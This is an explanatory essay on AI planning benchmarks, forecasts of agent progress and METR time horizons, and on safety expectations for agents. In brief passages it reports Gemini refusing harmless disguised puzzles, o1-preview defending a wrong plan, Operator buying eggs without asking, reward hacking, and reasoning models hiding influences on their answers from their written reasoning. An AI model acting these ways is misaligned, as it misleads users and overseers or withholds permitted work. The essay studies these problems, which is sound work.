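Valmeekam and colleagues built their test around Blocksworld, a standard problem in automated planning research. A hand moves coloured blocks on a table. It can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. For example, the red block might start on the blue one, with the blue and yellow blocks on the table, and the goal might be to have blue on yellow and yellow on red.

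It's tempting to start with the first part of the goal and put blue on yellow as soon as red is out of the way. But then yellow is stuck under blue and can't go on top of red. The tower has to go up from the bottom:

| Step | Ordinary Blocksworld | Disguised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Feast object a from object b |
| 2 | Put down red | Succumb object a |
| 3 | Pick up yellow | Attack object c |
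| 4 | Stack yellow on red | Overcome object c from object a |
| 5 | Pick up blue | Attack object b |
| 6 | Stack blue on yellow | Overcome object b from object c |

The right-hand column is the same plan in the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld, in which an object "craves" the one it is on top of. The model gets the full rules in these words. For example, it can "attack" an object only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold, which mean that nothing is on the block, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. Another version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits.

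Classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions, do equally well on every version because they use only the rules. A language model that used the rules should do only slightly worse when the wording is disguised, while one that relied on similarity to block-stacking problems in its training text should do much worse. The test is a little unfair because misleading words would probably slow people down too, but a model that fails it completely probably isn't using the rules much.

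### From GPT-3 to o1

In the original test, GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 problems, while 78% of people in a small study produced a valid plan. When the researchers showed GPT-3 a solved problem and changed only the order of the goals, it repeated the correct plan 77% of the time. It never successfully revised a plan after an unexpected change. In one answer, it stacked the red block on the blue one and then picked up the blue one, which was now underneath.

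The group kept testing new models on a fixed set of 600 problems, which had three to five blocks and needed 2 to 16 steps. A program checked the plans and accepted one only if every step was legal and the plan reached the goal. The table gives each model's better result from prompts with and without a worked example. The results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, and the others from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

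| System | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 62.6% | 3.5% | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The obvious remedies didn't help the older models much. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to track the position of every block as it went, which left its score on ordinary problems almost unchanged and raised it to 9% on the disguised ones. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a set of 1,000 solved problems brought it to about 20%. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised words back into blocks and hands. If it could translate and then plan, it should have got close to its usual 35%, but it reached only 10%. This is better evidence against the older models than the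 plain disguised scores, because unfamiliar words can no longer be the whole excuse. (Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on the disguised problems because it refused to answer them. Its safety filter rated all that attacking and feasting as possibly dangerous.)

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved nearly all the ordinary problems and was the first model to make real progress on the disguised ones. It took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem and cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, at almost no cost.

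o1-preview was less successful on larger problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and required at least 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. When given goals that no plan could achieve, it recognised only 27% as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. It defended one wrong answer by arguing that a block counted as "on" another if it was anywhere above it.

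### The 2025 models against a classical planner

A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, set much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The eight kinds of task included stacking up to 477 blocks, running lifts, and playing Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a warehouse. In the disguised tasks, random strings replaced the original names. Each model had one attempt per task and couldn't use any tools. LAMA, a strong classical planner, had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

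| System | Solved, ordinary words | Solved, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 tied with LAMA overall because it won by a wide margin on two of the eight kinds of task. On one of these, it solved all 45 problems while LAMA solved 15. LAMA did better on five of the other six, including Blocksworld, and the two tied on the last. The result shows that a language model could compete with a good planner overall, but not that it could replace one on any given task.

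Disguising the wording also lowered these models' scores much less than it had lowered GPT-4's, which fell by almost nine-tenths on the older and easier problems. GPT-5's score fell by about a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 6%. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning on the disguised tasks. On Blocksworld it solved 28 problems in disguise and 21 in plain words. That difference is probably luck, but it would have been hard to imagine for any model of 2023.

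The experiments with GPT-5 cost about $100. If that covers both versions of every task, each version cost about 14 cents, a third of what o1-preview had cost per problem with five blocks or fewer.

### Is a reasoning model still a language model?

In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group described ordinary language models as approximate retrievers. They described o1 as an approximate reasoner and called this new kind of system a large reasoning model. On this view, o1's success doesn't refute their earlier claims about language models.

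This distinction has some support. Outside the reasoning models, no model in the group's published tests solved more than about 10% of the disguised problems, even with a dictionary or a prompt to reason step by step. Reinforcement learning seems to have added something that text prediction and prompting hadn't. But the group was guessing about how o1 worked, because OpenAI kept the details secret, and DeepSeek R1 makes the distinction look less fundamental. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) treated R1 and DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model, as a matched pair because the two share the same underlying network, though their training differs. R1 still generates text one piece at a time, and it solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks that way.

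So the reply supports only the narrow claim that models trained mainly to predict text plan badly. It doesn't show that agents need another architecture, since a company that wanted a better planner in 2025 could start from a language model and train it further.

### Longer problems and *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sceptics could also point out that accuracy falls as problems get longer. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made this case in June 2025 with four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The team compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

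On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well short of their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

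*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the Tower of Hanoi puzzle tested whether models would write out a long list of moves. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move, too few for any model to write out the full solution. When asked for a short program that prints the solution instead, several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. But this test was preliminary, and the models could have memorised such a program because it is a textbook exercise.

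The token limit also can't explain failures on smaller puzzles. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models in Apple's study deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks. Nine disks need 511 moves, so the limit allows 125 tokens per move.

A better explanation is that ordinary slips add up over a long task. A model that made 99% of its moves correctly, whatever the size of the puzzle, would complete seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time. Its accuracy on each move would be constant, even though a graph of completed puzzles would seem to show a sudden collapse in reasoning. This doesn't explain the study's most interesting finding, the shrinking amount of reasoning.

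Apple's river-crossing puzzle had a different problem, because some versions of it cannot be solved. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple used a three-person boat for every group of more than three pairs. With six or more pairs, that puzzle has no solution, so a score of zero is not evidence that a model cannot plan.

The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, while a much shorter Blocksworld problem may offer dozens of choices at each step. Classical planners also fail on large problems, and LAMA solved only 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks. For a forecast, how far the limit moved matters most. In 2024, o1-preview mostly failed beyond 28 steps. A year later, Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 500 steps, in which a single illegal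 action would have made the plan invalid. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what such models can do.

### An outside checker

The sceptics' most constructive reply was a proposal to build planners from unreliable models. In an LLM-Modulo system, the language model suggests a plan and a separate program checks it. The checker reports any errors to the model, which tries again. The system outputs only plans that have passed, so they are guaranteed to be correct as long as the checker's rules are, even if the model plans poorly. The model can also help translate a request into formal rules and fill in missing details.

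With older models, this approach solved 82% of a sample of ordinary Blocksworld problems. On the disguised version, it solved only about 10%, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). A checker can't help much if the model almost never suggests a plan that works.

A checker helped a better model far more. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview up to ten rounds with a checker on their hardest problems.

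| Problems | o1-preview alone | With a checker | Cost alone | Cost with a checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 20 steps or more | 23.7% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

The Blocksworld result took seven rounds. Seven independent attempts, each with a 23.7% chance of success, would solve at most 85% of the problems (1 − 0.763⁷), so the model probably made some use of the checker's reports. A checker can also save money. On a calendar-scheduling test, the cheap model GPT-4o-mini with a checker scored 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70.

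This part of the sceptics' case has held up best. The coding agents of 2025 worked in much the same way, using a project's tests as the checker. But most everyday jobs have no complete set of rules to check against. No program can certify that a slide looks right or that a holiday will suit a family. A plan checker also can't show that a goal is impossible, because it can only reject individual plans.

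### The three claims at the end of 2025 and after

Valmeekam and colleagues' original measurement was correct, and models without reasoning training still planned badly in 2024. By the end of 2025, that measurement no longer described the best models, at least on problems stated in familiar words. These models were still far less efficient than the classical planner LAMA, which needed one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more on specialised chips.

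The claim that language models can't plan in principle was wrong, unless "language model" excludes any model trained with reinforcement learning. That definition would have misled anyone who used it in 2022 to predict that agents would fail, because ReAct already proposed adding reinforcement learning.

LeCun's position is harder to judge. His remark that current approaches were "necessary but not sufficient" would be true if reinforcement learning was the missing piece. But reinforcement learning relies on external rewards, which he had hoped to do without, and none of the results above required the kind of world model he proposed. Blocksworld doesn't test his larger concern, which was how a machine could learn about the physical world by watching it. At the end of 2025, there were useful coding agents that didn't use his architecture, but no reliable household robots of any design.

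By 2026 some researchers had adopted a stricter standard. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) takes it as established that frontier models can match classical planners on standard problems, and examines whether the models' plans are also optimal, meaning that no better plan exists. Its evidence for this parity is Corrêa and colleagues' study, in which only GPT-5 matched LAMA. Other researchers still disguise the problems by renaming actions. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), for example, renames "stack" as "act3".

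## How fast agents were expected to improve

Between GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, language models became far better at planning. Very few people in 2022 put a date or a probability on such progress, and most of those who did were forecasting AI in general. SayCan and ReAct gave no dates for better agents, and Adept said only "a few years". The numerical forecasts from 2022 therefore show how good informed people were at judging the speed of the field, but they aren't predictions about these three systems.

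### Surveys and a tournament

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 738 machine-learning researchers between June and early August 2022, before ACT-1 and ReAct appeared. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts later recalculated the date as 2060.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The forecast date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a little over a year. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Expectations for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average forecast moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the forecast date for the average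 task was now about two years closer.

These dates are uncertain because they depended on how the question was asked. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast was 2116. Respondents asked to name the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

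Most of the tasks dated from the 2016 survey, but a few of the newer ones describe work for an agent. In one, the AI gets a one-sentence instruction to download a language model and fine-tune it until it scores better on a benchmark. In another, it builds a website that can take payments. Respondents gave both at least even odds of being feasible by 2028, where "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could manage it within a year if it tried. Coding agents had probably met that standard by the end of 2025, so the forecast was somewhat slow but not badly wrong. Respondents were about as cautious as Marcus about robots, and expected it to take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house.

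The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, people who had predicted events unusually well in the past. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions settled by 2025. Four of these questions concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

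| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single 10% event isn't remarkable, but all four surprises were in the same direction. They aren't independent, though, because one unexpectedly fast trend in language models would affect every row. The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be. Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

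None of these four questions tests an agent, because a model can pass an exam without using a tool or recovering from a mistake. Someone could have predicted every score correctly in 2022 and still known little about when an agent would be able to book a flight.

### Kokotajlo's history of the future

Daniel Kokotajlo, who called ACT-1 a cool demo, had published a more detailed forecast in August 2021. *What 2026 Looks Like* is a story about how he thought each year from 2022 to 2026 might plausibly go.

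*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. (Its table lists totals of 8 and 6 for the last two groups, but those would account for only 33 predictions.) The share of correct predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, but the evaluator thought Kokotajlo had the overall pace right.

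The predictions that most impressed the evaluator were about business and computing power. Kokotajlo expected, for example, that in 2023 AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year, and that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. One of his predictions most closely related to agents was about Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with each other. He expected AI to beat people at it in 2025, but this happened in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* pointed out. His story also had excitement about AI assistants growing in 2023 and fading in 2024 when the assistants disappointed, which is a fair description of what happened to AutoGPT.

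Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called the 2021 essay's predictions "frighteningly accurate". They are impressive, but people went back to the essay partly because it had done well, and nobody has graded most of the other stories about the future written that year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasts about agents were hard to compare because every benchmark had its own scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring all tasks by how long they take a person. Their method at METR has four steps:

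1. Collect tasks of very different lengths that software can score. The first set had 170. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds, working out how to convert one data format into another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
2. Pay skilled people to do them and record their times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, it counts as a one-hour task.
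3. Run each agent about eight times on every task and count its successes.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the length of the task, and the fitting procedure finds h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

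Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour horizon for 50% success would then complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on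 GPT-5 for them, but Answer.AI's team had found with Devin that they couldn't predict which tasks it would complete.

### Horizons from 2022 to 2025

Most of the figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The GPT-3.5 figure comes from the original tasks. The estimates are approximate because they changed again in March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting.

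| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes. The number of doublings is

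log₂(320 / 3.5) ≈ 6.5,

and 32 months divided by 6.5 is about five months per doubling. Starting from GPT-4o instead gives six doublings in 18 months, or one every three months. The choice of starting point matters a lot, so METR fits a line through all the leading models. It got a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for the models since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024.

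Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar speed-up on several other measures, beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. The speed-up may be mostly limited to programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

The way agents failed also changed. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating an action that hadn't worked, as AutoGPT had done when it looped all night. Only 2 of o1's 32 failures had this cause, while half came from giving up too early.

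### Objections to the horizon

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. A five-hour horizon in programming is therefore almost useless for estimating how long a spreadsheet or travel-booking task an agent can manage.

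Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that even the software tasks are unrealistic, because each comes with clear instructions and an automatic score, while real work often has neither. Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at about the same rate on messier and less messy ones. This is good evidence against the view that the trend is an illusion, but it doesn't show whether an agent can do a particular job this year.

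The human times also come from people new to the code. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes at 50% reliability would correspond to between 18 minutes and about an hour of a maintainer's work. Dividing by five for 80% reliability leaves 4 to 13 minutes. This rough calculation helps explain how agents could have horizons of hours while METR found it hard to show in its own trials that they saved experts time.

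The 50% threshold is easy to defend as a measurement because the data are most informative there. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result. But users mostly care about higher reliability. Toby Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents would need two more doublings of the time horizon, or 14 months at the rate METR had then reported, to do at 80% reliability what they could already do at 50%.

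Other objections are statistical. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from about 3 to 12 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

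*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, while beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. An agent can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models went from 3 to 30 minutes between early 2024 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tasks. This effect can't explain the later growth from one hour to more than five during 2025.

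### The "year of agents"

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Much of the industry called 2025 the year of agents. Altman's prediction can be scored, unlike that slogan. Read narrowly, it requires agents to do work that companies would otherwise pay people for, and to visibly change what those companies produce.

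Programming came closest to expectations. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a September 2025 statement that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Companies were clearly paying for agents to do work, but it is less certain whether the companies' output had changed, since spending on a tool isn't evidence of what it produces.

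Outside programming, the claim was premature. AI Futures Project was grading a scenario that Kokotajlo and others had published in April 2025. In the scenario, personal assistants could order food or manage a budget but struggled to win users, while coding and research agents began to change those professions. The project judged both predictions about right. It was assessing its own forecast, but its verdict on assistants fits the poor record of computer-use agents that year.

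Forecasters who gave numbers for 2025 did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks. The medians were nearly exact on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning hadn't extended the existing trend.

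Some forecasts for 2025 were also too high. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score by then was 37.2%. The Planned Obsolescence blogger, who had registered predictions in December 2024, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. People usually expect forecasters to make the opposite mistake, underestimating test scores and overestimating their practical value.

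### Karpathy from 2022 to 2026

In an October 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Andrej Karpathy recalled World of Bits, an early OpenAI project that tried to teach agents to use a keyboard and mouse by reinforcement learning. The project came too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never books a flight by accident, so it gets no reward to learn from. Karpathy thought it was time to try again, starting from a model like GPT that already knew a good deal about the world. This was a good forecast of the form agents would take, and it was close to Yao's later explanation of why reinforcement learning began to work.

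His enthusiasm for AutoGPT the following April was less well placed, because the larger gains came from training.

In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the decade of agents" would be a better description than the year of agents. He had in mind an agent that a company could treat like an employee or intern. He thought the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough for that, couldn't use a computer well enough and didn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to solve.

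He changed his mind about coding agents within months. In February 2026 he wrote that they basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since, and in March he had one running experiments on a small AI model. The two views are compatible, since an agent can be very useful in a project with automatic tests long before it can replace an intern. His forecast of a decade can't be checked until about 2035. In October, though, an expert who was using these tools himself didn't foresee how useful he would find them by the new year, which suggests that even short-range forecasts of usefulness should have wide margins of error.

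### Faster growth in 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Extrapolating from METR's first results, a doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would have given about eight hours by November 2026, less than a third of the actual 27 hours. Kwa and colleagues also considered that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 might continue, which would have come much closer. Their main forecast was that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Going from 27 hours to 167 requires 2.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each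 would take until about September 2027.

People who took the newer trend into account when forecasting 2026 did better. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. So far, the horizon is between 16 and 32 hours.

Progress on work that needs judgement is harder to assess. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR found the models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

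*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. Some of the gap may arise because Naam inferred the estimates from models' scores on a general capability index. If the factor of 33 were accurate and OpenAI's internal horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, agents would need five doublings, or another year and a half, to do at work what the estimates imply they can do already. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than that.

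Kokotajlo's group drew a very different conclusion from the same autumn's evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecasts for AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance before 2029. Three years earlier, the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey had expected it to be 19 years before AI could carry out and write up a single high-quality machine-learning study.

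### Capability, usefulness and the delay between them

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how capable models would become, at least on tests with clear answers. By the end of 2024, forecasters had mostly stopped making this error, probably because they could extrapolate from a steep trend. Participants in the 2022 tournament could also have extrapolated from trends, but much of the acceleration had not happened yet.

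Altman and much of the industry expected agents to matter across the economy in 2025, but they mattered mainly in programming. Many people underestimated how useful agents would be in programming, where revenue grew faster than even a careful forecaster had predicted.

The delay between agents being able to do a task and people using them for it was harder to forecast, and hardly anyone tried. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, while Adept and those who promised a "year of agents" spoke as if capability and use would arrive together. The delay varied widely between occupations. Within months of agents being able to fix a good share of real bugs, many programmers refused to work without them. Office workers had agents that could do most short computer tasks by the end of 2025, but a year later most still did such tasks by hand.

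## What was expected about safety and oversight

One reason to keep doing a task by hand is that an agent can cause harm as well as fail. In 2022, some people expected that limiting a model to a fixed set of actions would keep it safe, and that its written reasoning would show why it acted. Others warned that agents connected to the outside world could do harm, and that people could take control of an agent through text it reads.

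### A fixed menu of actions

Ichter and Hausman saw a safety benefit in limiting SayCan's language model to a fixed list of skills. Yao and Cao relied on similar limits in the ReAct experiments. Their agent could visit only Wikipedia and WebShop, which held no private information, and it could not edit articles or make real purchases.

These limits worked, although a menu of permitted actions doesn't ensure that a given action is a good idea, which was Marcus's worry about the cat. They also depended on the agents doing very little. A robot limited to six kinds of action can't cause much damage or do much housework.

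ACT-1 had already moved away from a fixed menu of actions, since its options came from whatever page was open, and a page might include a button that deletes a customer's account. AutoGPT went further and ran code that the model had just written. Running code is technically one item on a menu, but it covers nearly everything the computer can do. By 2025 it was normal for agents to run code, because a coding agent that can't run tests or edit files isn't much use.

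Some of the controls that replaced the menu are rules in the scaffold. Claude Code, for instance, asks for permission by default before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something, and the user can approve particular commands in advance. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits its access to chosen files and websites. As with SayCan's menu, ordinary software enforces these controls whatever the model writes.

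Other controls rely on the model itself to judge when to check with the user. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before important steps such as placing an order, but it misunderstood a request from Geoffrey Fowler and bought eggs without asking him.

Confirmations also use up the time that an agent is supposed to save. If an agent takes 40 steps and the user spends five seconds approving each one, the approvals take 200 seconds, while the students in the OSWorld study needed a median of 112 seconds to do a whole task by hand. Users therefore have a strong reason to approve everything in advance, and those who approve each step may stop reading the requests after a while.

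Developers also began to test how models behave when they can choose among many actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests for computer use and coding, as well as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

Fixed menus of actions limited the harm that SayCan and ReAct could do, as expected, but developers gave up most of that protection once they wanted agents to do open-ended work.

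### Reading and editing an agent's reasoning

At each step, SayCan displayed its leading options with a language score and an affordance score for each. Ichter and Hausman thought that users could easily understand the robot's decisions from these scores, and that this would make it safe to interact with the robot in the real world.

A ReAct agent wrote its reasoning in sentences rather than numbers, so people could edit it. In one ALFWorld run, the agent failed after writing a false sentence in one of its thoughts. When a person deleted that sentence and added hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. The ReAct paper pointed out that editing two thoughts is much less work than typing tens of actions, but this was a single example.

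Reading the reasoning also revealed errors that checking only the answers would have missed. In a sample of successful HotpotQA runs, 6% of ReAct's correct answers came with invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% when the model reasoned without tools.

SayCan's scores determined what the robot did, but they didn't show why the language model had rated one skill above another. A written thought can give a reason, though not necessarily the true one. Marcus wanted a stronger assurance than either, but he saw no obvious way to apply to language models the formal verification that engineers use on microprocessors and large aircraft.

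Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer, and they often test this by adding a cue to the question. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer D. If a model switched to D, another model judged whether the reasoning described the cue as an influence. Merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count. The table shows how often the reasoning passed this test.

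| Cue | DeepSeek R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one answer | 34% | 2% |
| A black square beside one answer, which marked the right answer in earlier examples | 25% | 3% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% |
| The user doubts the answer and asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% |

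Reasoning training clearly helped, but R1 still failed to acknowledge the professor's influence in about four cases out of ten.

Chua and Evans suspected that ordinary models did worse because their training rewarded reasoning that looked good. They had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses, and it gave higher grades to those that didn't mention the cue's influence. This evidence is indirect, since they couldn't test the reward models that developers had used. But it suggests a problem with Adept's 2022 safety plan, which centred on large-scale human feedback and judged models by how well they satisfied users' preferences. If people reward explanations that look convincing, a model may learn not to mention awkward influences on its answers.

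In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested models with six kinds of hint and found lower rates of acknowledgment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models with the same kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

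Such figures depend a good deal on the method. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

 

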